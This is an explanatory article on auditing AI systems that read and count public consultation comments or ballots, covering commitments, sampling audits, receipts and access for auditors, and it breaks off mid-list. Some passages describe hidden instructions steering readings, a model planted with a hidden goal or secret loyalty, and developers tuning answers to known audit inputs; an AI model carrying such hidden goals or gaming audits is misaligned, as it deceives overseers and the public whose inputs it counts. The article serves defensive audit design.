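# Verifying that an AI-run vote or preference-aggregation system counts its inputs, and detecting a substituted system

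## What an AI aggregation system does and how its count can be false

An AI aggregation system is software that takes inputs from many people, interprets them with a trained model and reports a collective result, such as a winner, a ranking or a statement of what the group wants. Government departments use such systems to sort comments sent to public consultations, and some election authorities use related software to read handwritten ballot papers. Verifying such a system means checking that the published result follows from what people submitted, that nobody fixed it in advance, and that the software that ran is the software its operator announced. Most of the methods come from cryptography and from election auditing, which faced the same problem in the early 2000s, when paperless voting machines came into wide use.

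Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, describes a voting rule as a function from people's preferences to an outcome. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) extends that description to deployed AI systems. The description suits an auditor because a function has inputs that somebody can list. A function that gives the same answer whatever its inputs are is also easy to define, even where it is hard to detect.

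### One comment on its way to the total

Suppose a town council asks residents what to do with an old station site, and 10,000 people answer in their own words. The council's system reports 4,600 comments for housing, 4,000 for a park and 1,400 for a market, so housing leads by 600, or 6% of all comments. The council is the operator because it runs the system and publishes the result. An auditor is anyone independent of the council who checks its claim.

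One resident writes, "I know people need homes, but my children need somewhere to run, and there is nowhere left." At intake, the web form stores her text under a number. This stored copy is the record, and the system uses only the record from then on. In the eligibility check, a program compares her postcode with the town boundary and looks for other records from the same person. In the reading step, a language model receives the record and an instruction to name the option the writer prefers, and it returns "park". The aggregation rule, here "most readings wins", adds one to the park's total. Finally, the council publishes a report with the totals, probably along with a page of explanation and some quotations.

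Her comment mentions homes first. A hasty reader would file it under housing, and nothing in the published figure of 4,600 would show it.

In practice, reading responses takes more than one question to a model. Consult, a tool that the British government's Incubator for AI built for consultation responses, runs a chain of prompts, described in a May 2025 transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The chain first adds background to the consultation question. The model, GPT-4o in that record, then labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It draws up topics from batches of responses grouped by that label, merges duplicates and rewords the remaining topics in neutral terms. It then returns to each response and assigns topics from the finished list, with a reason for each choice. The reading of one response therefore depends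 on a list that the model made from all of them. If a wish is lost in the merging, no response can be assigned to it, however many people expressed it. A resident who wants the station building left alone has much the same problem, because the choice for the site is limited to three fixed options.

### What these systems read, and who uses them

The narrowest task is reading marks on ballots. Australian voters number their Senate preferences by hand, and the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC) scans the papers and turns the numbers into data. According to the AEC's *Central Senate Scrutiny*, commission staff settle any discrepancy found in verification, and the parties' observers may watch. Sorting free text, as Consult does, is harder because the writer never marked an option. Other systems summarise opinions or predict what people would choose. The Habermas Machine, a research system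 from Google DeepMind, does both by drafting statements for a group and predicting how each member would rank them.

As of late 2026, sorting free text has the clearest record of official use. The British government runs around 500 consultations a year and spends an estimated £20 million on processing the answers, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, an official account of its sorting tool, Consult. By July 2026 demand for Consult exceeded capacity, and its sign-up page, *Consult* (2026), announced a waiting list ahead of a full rollout across government in 2027. The Department for Transport (DfT) has developed a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute. PlanAI, which English councils have used to analyse comments on local plans, is the closest match to the station site. In MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis*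 (2026), a trial participant called it a powerful support tool but not a replacement for planning officers' expertise.

To test how accurately Consult reads responses, DSIT had two policy advisers label 200 responses to each of three questions, and took a senior adviser's answers as correct. On whether a response was for or against the proposal, the model matched the senior adviser about 85% of the time, comparable to the two advisers. On themes, the model matched the senior adviser 62% of the time and the two advisers did so 70–73% of the time, though they agreed with each other only 62% of the time. In a later trial on a Scottish consultation, reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and their changes hardly affected the ranking of themes. The stable ranking is reassuring for anyone who only wants the order of concerns. But the government was testing its own tool,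 and reviewers who start from the machine's answer may accept themes they would not have assigned themselves.

Whether AI counts any binding public vote depends on the definition of AI. In the summer of 2026, an opinion piece at Common Dreams stated that "AI is not yet counting votes" in American elections, but noted that ten North Carolina counties had tried automated signature checks. The software failed to match about 11% of signatures, though the trial did not affect whether any ballot was accepted. If AI means language models, the statement also seems true outside the United States, since no published account shows an election authority using one to count binding votes.

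If AI includes character recognition, it has been used to count election ballots for years. Elections ACT's *Scanning of ballot papers* says that recognition software identified the preferences on every formal paper ballot in Canberra's 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections, and that people handled those it could not read. The Bihar State Election Commission listed "OCR-based counting" (optical character recognition) among its reforms for local elections in April 2026, but the phrase does not make clear whether the software produces the count or checks it. In 2021, Rediff reported, Bihar used an AI video system called JARVIS to read the displays of voting machines, and an official described this as automating the *verification* of the count. Georgia used text recognition to audit its 2024 presidential count rather than produce it, and GovTech reported that the two differed by five votes for Donald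 Trump and fourteen for Kamala Harris.

The definition matters legally. In 2023, Arizona's legislature passed a bill to bar AI from every machine used in elections, but the governor vetoed it. The Arizona House of Representatives' summary of the bill, *SB 1565*, cites a federal definition of AI that covers any machine-based system making predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set. That definition easily covers a handwriting recogniser.

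### Five ways for a count to be false

A false total can come from an honest error, which is unintended and favours no option in particular. Bias is also unintended, but it skews the result in the same direction each time, so adding more inputs does not remove it. A steered result depends partly on the inputs, but somebody pushes it towards one option. A predetermined result would have been the same whatever people had written. A substituted system is a model, program, instruction or data set that runs in place of the announced one. It might count correctly, but tests of the announced system no longer apply to it.

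Each of these can enter at each stage. For the station site they might look like this:

| Stage | Honest error | Bias | Steered result | Predetermined result | Substituted system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | A server fault loses 40 comments | The form fails on old phones, whose owners favour the park | Staff delete some park comments | Comments go to a folder that no program opens | Last year's survey answers stand in for the comments |
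| Eligibility check | Two neighbours with one name pass for one person | Address matching fails more often for tenants | Staff apply the duplicate test to park comments only | The filter rejects comments until housing leads | An old filter runs, with a different town boundary |
| Reading | The model takes sarcasm at its word | The model misreads non-native English more often | A hidden instruction sends doubtful comments to housing | The model hands out labels to fill a quota | A cheaper model runs |
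| Aggregation rule | One batch enters the sum twice | Only the first wish counts, and the form mentions housing first | The council picks a rule after seeing the readings | The program prints fixed totals | A weighted count replaces "most readings wins" |
| Report | A typist swaps two digits | The summary quotes mostly fluent writers | The text calls a modest lead a mandate | The council wrote the text before the form closed | The text describes another run |

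Clerical errors deserve as much attention as deliberate tampering. CITP Blog's *Publish the Poll Tapes* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes one of Rush Holt's early elections to the US Congress, in which the county clerk's election-night report showed his opponent winning. Holt's volunteers had copied down the totals in almost every precinct. Someone had transcribed one precinct's figures wrongly, by more than the margin of victory. According to the post, transporting and adding up results is, if anything, more error-prone than the counting inside each machine. An AI system with a carefully tested reading stage can likewise fail when it transfers or adds up the results.

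The direction of a model's errors affects the outcome more than their number does. Suppose the comments on the station site are really tied, with 4,300 for housing, 4,300 for the park and 1,400 for the market. A model that misreads 15% of the housing and park comments at random, each as the other, makes about 1,290 mistakes, but they nearly cancel, and the false lead is typically around 66 (one standard deviation). A model that misreads just 300 park comments as housing, and makes no other mistake, produces 4,600 against 4,000, the lead the council reported.

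Random errors can still do harm because they take more votes from the leading option than from the trailing one. The 15% model would shrink a true lead of 600 to about 420. *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (2022) cautions that even random errors may not be politically neutral. It notes that errors can arise in the image, in the interpretation of a character by a human or computer, and in the storage of the data.

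### Why a convincing report is no evidence of a count

The exact totals, the explanation of what residents care about and the twenty quotations in the council's report don't show whether housing won, however well the report reads. Out of 10,000 comments, the council could find twenty eloquent ones for housing whether it led, tied or lost. It could also find twenty for the market, which came last.

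Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, compares biased AI aggregation to sham elections. Authoritarian governments hold votes whose outcome they have already secured because voting lends them a "veneer of legitimacy". Designers of an AI system could likewise run a biased aggregation and claim that they are only deferring to the public. The summary of the paper at GCRI, the institute that Baum directs, shows a ballot from the 1938 referendum on Nazi Germany's annexation of Austria, on which the circle for "Ja" is larger than the other. Some voters surely marked that circle with conviction, and a newspaper could have printed their reasons, but their sincerity would not have been evidence that the count was accurate.

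Baum also describes how a designer can steer the result without forging anything. There are usually several defensible ways to decide who counts, how to measure what they want and how to combine the answers. The designer can work out which of them produces the preferred outcome, then adopt it and give respectable reasons. For example, the council might find that counting every wish in a comment favours the park, while counting only the main wish favours housing. Both rules are reasonable, but the council would be steering the result if it chose between them after seeing the readings.

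The comparison is limited because Baum writes mainly about AI systems that would take their own values from society at large, and he found few in operation in 2024, most of them for research. He is also concerned with people who want a particular outcome, but a well-meaning council with a faulty model would publish an equally polished report. If a language model writes that report, its quotations also need checking. The Common Dreams author, who works in health informatics, points to AI systems that cite studies that do not exist.

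### Software independence

American elections faced this problem with voting machines. After the disputed presidential election of 2000, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act of 2002, and many places bought machines that recorded and tallied votes electronically. The original models kept no paper record, so a mistake in the software or a deliberate change to it could alter the outcome without leaving a trace.

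*A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) explains why inspecting the code is not enough. The analysis is immensely difficult and expensive, and vendors and contracts often restrict access. Even a complete proof that the code is right would not show that the same version ran on every machine throughout the voting period, so a substituted system could go undetected.

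Ronald Rivest and John Wack therefore proposed a different requirement in 2006. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software "cannot cause an undetectable change or error in an election outcome". It is *strongly* software-independent if officials can also correct the outcome without holding the election again. However good its software is, a system needs evidence outside that software that would contradict a false result, so the requirement could cover both paper ballots and cryptographic schemes. Version 2.0 of the US Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, adopted on 10 February 2021, includes the requirement.

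Jamroga and colleagues turn the wording into a formal condition. Let S be the correct software, S′ any altered version of it, and *a* an audit, a procedure that examines the evidence from a run and either passes or fails it. The condition holds if, for every S′, either all runs of S′ give results that S could also have given, or at least one run of S′ fails the audit. This condition is weak because one failed run of each S′ is enough to satisfy it; their stronger version requires every run with a wrong result to fail. They add that the property belongs to a system together with a set of audits, and that an audit that is illegal or unaffordable makes no difference. They also observe that the original wording, read literally, allows an arrangement that rejects every outcome, because it sets no penalty for false alarms. A system that permits audits also does not ensure that anyone performs them.

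Two phrases in the condition are hard to apply when the software is a language model. The first is "results that S could also have given". A model may interpret the same comment differently on two occasions, so the announced system could have produced a range of totals, and a shift small enough to stay within that range would still pass. The second is "wrong result". For paper ballots, *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended* (Rivest, 2018) distinguishes the reported vote, which the scanner produces, from the actual vote, which a person would find by examining the paper. It defines the correct result as that of a full manual count, even though such counts are imperfect. Free text has no equally firm reference. The two advisers in the Consult trial often disagreed over themes, though it is simpler to judge whether a comment is for or against a proposal, or whether it favors a park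 or housing.

If the council keeps only its totals, its system lacks the property. If it keeps all 10,000 records and lets an auditor reread them, the auditor can check the totals against them. But the web form made those records, and our resident has not seen hers. Voters in Georgia are in a similar position because the official count there relies on a QR code, which they cannot read by eye. Thanawala and Brumback (2026) reported in June, in *Georgia’s QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms*, that lawmakers had put off changing the method until 2028.

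### How many checks it takes to find a fault

An auditor who cannot check everything can draw items at random. If a share *p* of the items is false, one random draw misses the false ones with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* independent draws all have to miss, the probability is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one false item is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

In the station case, the 300 misread park comments are 3% of all records. With *p* = 0.03 and *n* = 100, the formula gives 1 − 0.97^100, or a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them. The formula assumes that each record is put back before the next draw, so an auditor who never draws the same record twice has a very slightly better chance. The total number of records barely matters if it is much larger than the sample. If 3% of a million records were misread, 100 checks would still give about a 95% chance of finding one.

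Rarer faults take larger samples to find. For the same 95% chance of finding at least one false item, the auditor needs 299 draws if 1% of items are false and 2,995 if 0.1% are. To have that chance of finding a single lost comment among 10,000, she would have to check 9,500 of them. A sample can therefore be large enough to protect the result but still miss one resident's lost comment.

The formula also works only if the auditor recognises a false item when she sees one, and if even one is evidence of a problem. That holds for things that should never happen, such as a record that differs from what the resident sent, but much less well for readings. If the council's model agrees with a careful human about 85% of the time, as Consult did on the simpler question, a hundred checks of an honest count will turn up about fifteen disagreements, so finding at least one is no evidence that the count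 is false. The auditor then has to work out how many of them switch park to housing, how many switch housing to park, and whether the difference could account for the lead. Election officials do something similar in risk-limiting audits, which check random samples in a way that caps the chance of confirming a wrong outcome. In Australia, the AEC's *Senate ballot paper sampling outcomes statement* for 2025 describes an independent comparison of sampled papers with the electronic data, in samples sized for 95% confidence. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) advised the commission on the probability that a given rate of discrepancies would have changed who won.

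## Fixing the claim, the access and the pass mark before the inputs arrive

Once the council has published its totals, anyone can work out which definition of an error, and which tolerance for errors, would help their side. The council and the auditor therefore have to agree, before the web form opens, on what the council will claim, what the auditor may inspect, and how large a discrepancy overturns the result.

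### Claims that can fail

No auditor can check the claim "Our system counted everyone fairly", because nothing she finds would contradict it. If she shows that the system turned away commuters, the council can answer that "everyone" meant residents. If she shows that the model took sarcasm literally, the council can answer that this was fair because it treated everyone's sarcasm the same way.

For the station site, the council could make these claims instead:

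1. Anyone aged 16 or over who lives inside the town boundary, as mapped on 1 March, may take part. If a person sends several comments, only the last one counts.
2. The reading "for the park" means that the writer wants a park more than any other use. If she praises several uses, the reading follows the one she would keep if she could have only one. The same definition applies to housing and the market.
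3. A text that names no option, or backs two equally, gets the reading "unclear". The council reports how many there are and adds them to no option's total.
4. Every record counts once, and the option with the most readings wins.
5. If the two leading options tie, a coin tossed at a public meeting decides.

An auditor can look for a counterexample to each of these claims. An accepted comment from outside the boundary would disprove claim 1. For claim 2, take the mother who wrote that people need homes, but her children need somewhere to run. Under that claim her comment counts as support for the park, so a system that counted it any other way would disprove the claim.

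Claim 3 would also have exposed an oddity in the published result. The figures of 4,600, 4,000 and 1,400 add up to exactly 10,000, so the system assigned every comment to an option. Some of 10,000 freely written comments surely named no option. Suppose there were 800 of these, and the system put 700 under housing and 100 under the park. Housing and the park would then be tied at 3,900 clear comments each, and housing's whole lead would come from people who expressed no preference.

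The council should also say beforehand whether the result will bind it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) grades collective decisions from level 0 to level 5 by how much power an authority hands over. At level 1 the result only informs the authority. At level 2 the authority must carry out the result unless it amends or vetoes it using a procedure or criteria that the authority fixed in advance. From level 3 the result is binding. A council that leaves this open can treat the result as binding if housing wins and as advisory if the park wins.

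### How the rules can decide the result

A council can rig the outcome without altering any comment. Three choices allow this, which Baum (2020) calls standing (who counts), measurement (what they want) and aggregation (how the answers combine). Baum's examples of manipulation include giving standing only to allies, asking loaded questions, restricting the options and gerrymandering. In the table below, nobody in the town changes their mind, and the model reads every comment correctly.

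| Rules | Housing | Park | Market | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents only, three options, equal weight | 4,600 | 4,000 | 1,400 | Housing |
| Standing: 1,000 commuters may also take part | 4,750 | 4,800 | 1,450 | Park |
| Measurement: the form lists council flats and private houses separately | 2,500 and 2,100 | 4,000 | 1,400 | Park |
| Aggregation: people within 500 metres of the site count twice | 5,000 | 5,050 | 1,450 | Park |

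All four sets of rules are defensible. Commuters walk past the site every day, and neighbours will live beside whatever replaces the station. The council can't avoid the choice by putting it to a public vote, because that vote would also need a list of voters. Baum points out that somebody has to impose these decisions, and outsiders may also influence them by hacking the system or putting pressure on its designers. He doesn't think all such influence is bad. The women's suffrage movement, for example, changed who had standing.

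An auditor can therefore certify that the council drew the boundary before any comments arrived and didn't change it afterwards, but not that it drew the right boundary. A council with a private opinion poll may still know in advance which boundary favours housing. Publishing the draft rules a month early, so that the park's supporters can object, would help more with this than any cryptography.

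When an AI does the reading, measurement involves choices that residents never see, such as the model and the wording of its instructions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much these choices matter. They repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, using 18 models and several paraphrases of each instruction. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

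Their definition of a feasible manipulation is short. Let Φ be the set of reasonable configurations, and let θ̂(φ) be the conclusion that configuration φ leads to. A false conclusion θ′ is feasible if

θ̂(φ) = θ′ for at least one φ in Φ.

A manipulator needs only one combination of model and paraphrase that gives the desired result, because only that one is reported. By choosing among the models and paraphrases, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. They could also hide 98.1% of the real effects and reverse the direction of 68.3%. They write that a manipulated analysis is then virtually impossible to tell from a legitimate one.

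These percentages don't carry over directly to a vote. A few changed labels can push a result across a threshold of statistical significance, while a true tie becomes a lead of 600 only if the errors in one direction outnumber those in the other by 300. But Baumann and colleagues found that the risk was greatest near the threshold, where error rates approached 70%, and a close vote carries a similar risk. If housing and the park were truly tied, each configuration would have a roughly even chance of putting housing ahead. A council that tried five independent configurations would have a 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%, chance of finding at least one that did. Real configurations share many errors, so the chance would be lower, but trying them takes little effort.

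Wrong conclusions can arise without bad intent. Even the strongest models in the study led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses, and wording the instructions carefully made little difference. The study recommends that researchers register every configuration choice in advance and report every combination they try.

### Committing to the files

The council can prove that it made its choices early by publishing a commitment. This relies on a hash function, a public calculation that turns a file of any length into a short number. With SHA-256, a common choice, the number has 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different number. The council would proceed as follows:

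1. It puts every file that affects the result into one folder and stops editing them.
2. It computes the hash of each file and writes the names and hashes in a list.
3. It computes the hash of that list. The resulting 64 characters stand for the whole folder, because a change to any file would change the list and therefore its hash.
4. Before the form opens, it prints the 64 characters in the local newspaper and gives them to the auditor.
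5. After the count, it hands over the folder. The auditor repeats steps 2 and 3 and compares her result with the newspaper.

To cheat, the council would have to prepare two different folders with the same hash. With SHA-256 that should take about 2^128 attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make. Older functions such as MD5 and SHA-1 are unsuitable because researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same hash.

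The council may want to keep its instructions to the model secret until the form closes, so that nobody words a comment to exploit them. A plain hash doesn't reliably hide a short text, since anyone can guess the wording, hash the guess and compare. The council can prevent this by adding a long random string *r* to the instructions *m*, publishing the hash of the two together, and revealing both after the form closes.

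The folder for the station site should contain:

- the question, the form, the eligibility rules and the five claims;
- the code for every stage, including the duplicate check and the final addition;
- the model's weights, which are the numbers it acquired in training;
- every instruction to the model, with any examples and any list of topics;
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words;
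- the random seed, the starting number for that element of chance, without which the council could run the model ten times and keep the run it liked;
- the type of processor and the exact version of each piece of software;
- the rule for deciding whether the result passes the audit.

*Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* (Hartnell and Battaglia, 2024) proposes similar rules for online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. Code versions stay fixed, including those of any outside software the code uses, and the same inputs must always give the same output. Several operators run the task separately, and the organisation accepts a result only if, say, three of five submit matching hashes. This works well for a calculation with one exact answer, such as tracing who delegated a vote to whom. It works less well for a language model, because rounding differs slightly between processors.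 That can occasionally change how the model reads an input, and one changed reading changes the hash of the whole result. The folder should therefore record which processor was used, which the auditor may also need to know to re-run the committed model later.

Many councils couldn't complete the folder, because a council that rents a model over the internet never holds the weights and can't hash them. According to the government's 2025 record, Consult used GPT-4o, which is rented this way. The council can commit to a version name, but then has to trust the provider about what runs under it. A model with publicly available weights avoids the problem.

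A dishonest council could also publish twenty commitments in twenty obscure places, each to a different instruction, and later reveal only the one that favoured housing. The newspaper notice should therefore state that its commitment is the only valid one. Even then, a matching hash proves only that the files existed when the notice was published, not that the council ran them.

### Seven criteria from outside vote counting

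Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, ask for more than a record of which model ran. They write about deliberative polls, in which people read arguments before they vote and software selects which of the submitted arguments each voter sees. The tally in these polls is public and easy to check, but the selection is opaque. In an AI aggregation system the tally itself is opaque, so it is worth checking the station count against their seven criteria.

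| Criterion | Test | The station count |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Run the system twice on frozen data; the outputs must match | Passes if settings, seed and processor stay fixed |
| Evidence locality | Change an item outside the declared neighbourhood; the score must not move | Passes if the model reads each comment alone; fails if it first builds a topic list from all of them, as Consult does |
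| Author blindness | Swap the authors' identities; the ranking must not change | Passes if the model sees only the text |
| Semantic abstinence | Replace each text with a meaningless label; the output must not change | Fails, because reading the text is the task |
| Reproducibility | Rebuild any past output from the archive | Passes if the council keeps the folder and all records |
| Contestability | Break the output into parts and trace each to public evidence | The total breaks into single readings, but a reading has no further parts to check |
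| Configurability | Give two participants different settings; each must get a different and correct output | Unsuitable, because a collective total needs one rule for everybody |

Syed and colleagues claim that a learned ranker, a model trained to put items in order, fails four of these by construction: locality, abstinence, reproducibility and contestability. No amount of engineering would help, in their view. (Their comparison table is harsher and marks six failures, sparing only determinism.)

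The claim about reproducibility seems too strong. Syed and colleagues argue that rebuilding an output needs the exact saved copy of the model, but an operator can save one. They answer that outsiders still couldn't verify that the rebuilt calculation was the one that ran. That is true, but it applies equally to a simple published formula on the council's server. They accept this, and would rather have participants run the formula on their own machines. Locality also depends on the design, since a frozen model that reads comments one at a time satisfies it.

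Abstinence and contestability are harder to dismiss. A model's reason for reading a comment as "park" is just another output of the model. Greater accuracy wouldn't change this, so Syed and colleagues see no point in testing their rule against a learned ranker. They compare their criteria to the secret ballot, which nobody defends as a more accurate measure of preferences. From roughly 17,000 simulated polls, they estimated that their rule reduced coverage of the available arguments by about three percentage points. However, the voters were software agents, and the estimate doesn't measure whether votes were counted.

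Taken literally, abstinence would rule out any count of free text, including one by human clerks, who also have to read. But Syed and colleagues allow a model to label a text while its author is still there to see the label and correct it. The station form could do this by showing the mother "We read this as: for the park" after she submits her comment and asking her to confirm. Her record would then contain a choice she made herself, and adding up such choices requires no reading. The method doesn't help people who send letters, and some people who use the form will click "confirm" without looking. Even so, it would remove more doubt than most of the audits that could follow.

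### What the auditor may see

Auditors of AI systems usually get black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish this from white-box access to a model's internal workings, and from "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documentation and deployment details. They object that an auditor with only black-box access can't study a system's parts separately. If a test comment for the park is missing from the total, she can't tell whether the duplicate check dropped it or the model misread it. A developer who knows the test inputs can also adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

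*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. Only teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model did not.

The case for black-box access is that it is cheap, works on any kind of model and exposes fewer secrets. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum an auditor needs, because it yields evidence about the specific system under audit and lets her test cases that haven't occurred yet. That position is compatible with Casper's, since a minimum may still be insufficient. But the paper also treats black-box results as guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This holds only if the system that answers the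 auditor is also the one that reads the residents' comments, so the guarantee fails if one system has been substituted for the other.

A reference copy, which the auditor runs on her own machine, gives her more than black-box access but less than full access. She can feed it all 10,000 records and compare its readings with the published ones, and the council can't tell which inputs are tests. Full access adds the training data, the server logs and the staff's explanations. Developers often resist wider access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues propose secure rooms, legal safeguards and controlled interfaces that let an auditor run any analysis without being able to copy the weights.

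For the station site, access to the records matters more than access to the model, because people can recount the comments without understanding the software. A reference copy of the model helps the verifier find out where a discrepancy came from. She needs the training data only if she suspects a hidden trigger, such as a phrase that makes the model choose housing. The council should promise the records and the reference copy in advance, and state what finding would oblige it to open the rest.

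### Who appoints the auditor and who draws the sample

The council owns the station site and might earn more by selling it to a housebuilder than by planting trees. If so, it shouldn't choose its auditor alone or be able to withhold her fee if it dislikes her findings. The Foundation for American Innovation describes the same conflict in the United States, where it says the agencies able to test AI models for hidden loyalties all belong to the executive branch. It argues that these agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the executive itself. The executive also controls contracts and export licences that AI companies depend on, so a company may try to please its evaluator without being asked. The think tank proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office.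 It offers no evidence that any administration has planted such a loyalty, but the incentive alone is a good reason to separate the roles.

A small town could borrow a remedy from election law. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) require the official in charge to appoint an audit board at least 15 days before election day. Under an older version of the rule, the county chairs of the major parties nominated the board's members. The council could likewise let the housing campaign and the park campaign nominate one reader each, and it could pay the whole fee into a separate account before the form opens.

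If the council knows which records the auditor will draw, it can correct those readings and leave the rest uncorrected. It therefore has to finalize all 10,000 readings and publish their hash before anyone draws the random sample. Washington's election rules used this order in 2022. Under the Washington State Legislature's *WAC 434-261-116*, counties submitted their results and lists of ballots by the sixth day after the election, and officials drew the random number in public on the seventh.

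A program uses that number as its seed to generate a long series of record numbers. The same seed always gives the same series, so anyone can check that the auditor drew the right records. For its 2025 audit, Colorado rolled twenty ten-sided dice at a public meeting (Colorado Department of State, *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election*, 2025). That gives 10^20 possible seeds, too many for anyone to prepare for. California also guards against a roller who has practised controlling the dice, by letting officials pick members of the public at random to roll them (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 2 § 20120*).

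In the station case, the council must fix the model's seed before the comments arrive, but nobody may know the sample's seed until the readings are final.

### The decision rule

The council's pass mark has to be a formula that compares the errors with the lead, because the council doesn't know before the count how large the lead will be. A fixed error rate, such as "no more than 5% of readings may be wrong", also ignores the direction of the errors. If the model filed 500 park comments under housing, it would stay within the 5% and still add 1,000 to housing's lead over parks.

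The auditor can score each record she rereads by its effect on that lead. A housing reading that should have been "park" scores 2, because housing loses one and the park gains one. A housing reading that should have been "market" or "unclear" scores 1, as does a market or unclear reading that should have been "park". Errors in the other direction get the same scores with a minus sign, and all other records score 0. The average score multiplied by 10,000 estimates how much too large the published lead is.

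Suppose she rereads 500 records and finds 25 housing readings that should have been "park", 19 park readings that should have been "housing", and no other errors. The scores add up to 2 × (25 − 19) = 12, or 0.024 per record. Housing's lead is therefore overstated by an estimated 240, which makes the corrected lead 360. But the standard error of that estimate is about 265, so the overstatement could still be 600 or more, which would wipe out the lead.

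A rule for the station site might then say:

- The auditor confirms the result if, at 95% confidence, the overstatement is smaller than the lead.
- If it might be larger, she doubles the sample, at most twice.
- If the result still isn't clear, or if the council's files don't match its commitment, people read all 10,000 comments and their count replaces the system's.
- The council annuls the result and starts again if the records themselves can't settle the matter, for instance because 600 comments have vanished or someone has altered 300.

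If the model was substituted but the records are intact, the council doesn't need a new consultation, because people can still count the comments. At a minute per comment, a full count would take one reader about 167 hours. The council should set aside the money beforehand, or it will be tempted to conclude that nothing went wrong to avoid paying for the count.

Without a rule, the council would call the estimate of 240 well within tolerance, while the park's supporters would call it proof of a broken system. The council could also keep ordering new samples until one passed. If each sample has a 5% chance of confirming a wrong result, the chance that at least one of five independent samples does so is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. The two doublings above raise the same problem on a smaller scale, so the auditor has to choose a statistical method that accounts for repeated looks at the data and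 name it in the committed folder.

How much risk to accept is a political choice. In Colorado audits that compare sampled ballots with the machine's readings, the Secretary of State may allow at most a 5% chance of confirming a wrong outcome in statewide contests and 10% in countywide ones. A council that will treat the count as advice might accept 10%, but it should accept less risk if the result obliges it to build.

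## Checking that every input was recorded and that the records add up

The hash in the newspaper protects the council's rules but not the comments, which arrive later. Staff or faulty software can still alter a comment, lose it, or add one that nobody wrote. Researchers on electronic voting divide this problem into three checks, which Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues (2014), in *End-to-end verifiability*, explain to election officials roughly as follows:

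1. *Cast as intended:* the voter can check that the system took down what she chose.
2. *Recorded as cast:* she can check that the same record appears in a public list of everything the system received.
3. *Tallied as recorded:* anyone can check that the total follows from that list.

A system with all three is *end-to-end verifiable*, as long as people can choose the software they check with. If the council's own website displays a green tick and the words "Your comment was counted", the resident still has to trust the council. By 2014 Benaloh and colleagues had examined many commercial voting products and knew of none that met the full definition.

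### Cast as intended

For a plain comment, the first check is easy. After the mother presses "send", the form shows her the stored record and she reads it. The form has to show her the copy that will be counted, because software can show one text and store another. Similarly, some American voting machines take the voter's choices on a screen and print them on a paper ballot, so a compromised machine could display the right names and print others.

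Encryption makes the check harder. Suppose residents can simply tick an option, and their phones encrypt each tick so that nobody sees who chose what. The mother then has a long number in front of her that could stand for the park or for housing. The usual solution is the Benaloh challenge:

1. Her phone encrypts her choice and shows her the result.
2. She decides whether to cast this ballot or challenge it.
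3. If she challenges it, the phone reveals the random number it used. A second device can then redo the encryption and see whether it contains "park". The ballot is now void, because it is no longer secret.
4. She starts again, and eventually casts a ballot that she hasn't challenged.

The voter never opens the encrypted ballot she casts. The method works because the phone has to produce the encryption before she decides whether to challenge it or cast it. A hundred random challenges would very probably expose software that falsifies 3% of ballots. Benaloh and colleagues call it crucial that the software can't predict who won't challenge, because it could then falsify only those people's ballots and avoid detection.

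### Receipts and the public record

The second check needs a digitally signed receipt. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute from a file, but that anyone can verify with the matching public key. The mother's receipt would hold her record's number, a hash of her comment combined with a random string, and the council's signature on both. After the form closes, the council publishes the public record, an append-only list that is the same for everyone. If her record is missing from the list, she can use the receipt to prove that the council accepted her comment.

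The signature also protects the council, because anyone can forge an unsigned receipt and claim that a comment has vanished, which Benaloh and colleagues call a defaming attack. But a dishonest server could put invalid signatures on the receipts of comments it is going to drop. The mother's phone therefore has to verify the signature immediately, using an app that doesn't come from the council, while she can still resend the comment. Resending does no harm because only each person's last comment counts.

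If the server doesn't send a commenter a receipt, she has no evidence that she submitted anything. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh et al., 2017) calls a system *collection-accountable* if any voter who finds her vote missing already has evidence that would convince an outsider. A web form alone can't guarantee that, so the council should also accept comments on paper and give each commenter a stamped copy.

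Scantegrity II, a paper system that Takoma Park, Maryland, used for a binding election, shows the voter a short code only after she marks her choice. Anyone making a false complaint would have to guess the code. The codes usually have two letters, which allows 676 combinations, so about three out of 2,000 false complaints would include the correct code.

The council may not want to publish 10,000 texts, and few residents would download them. A *Merkle tree*, an invention of the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets each resident find her record without the rest:

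1. The council hashes every record, each with its own random string.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 5,000.
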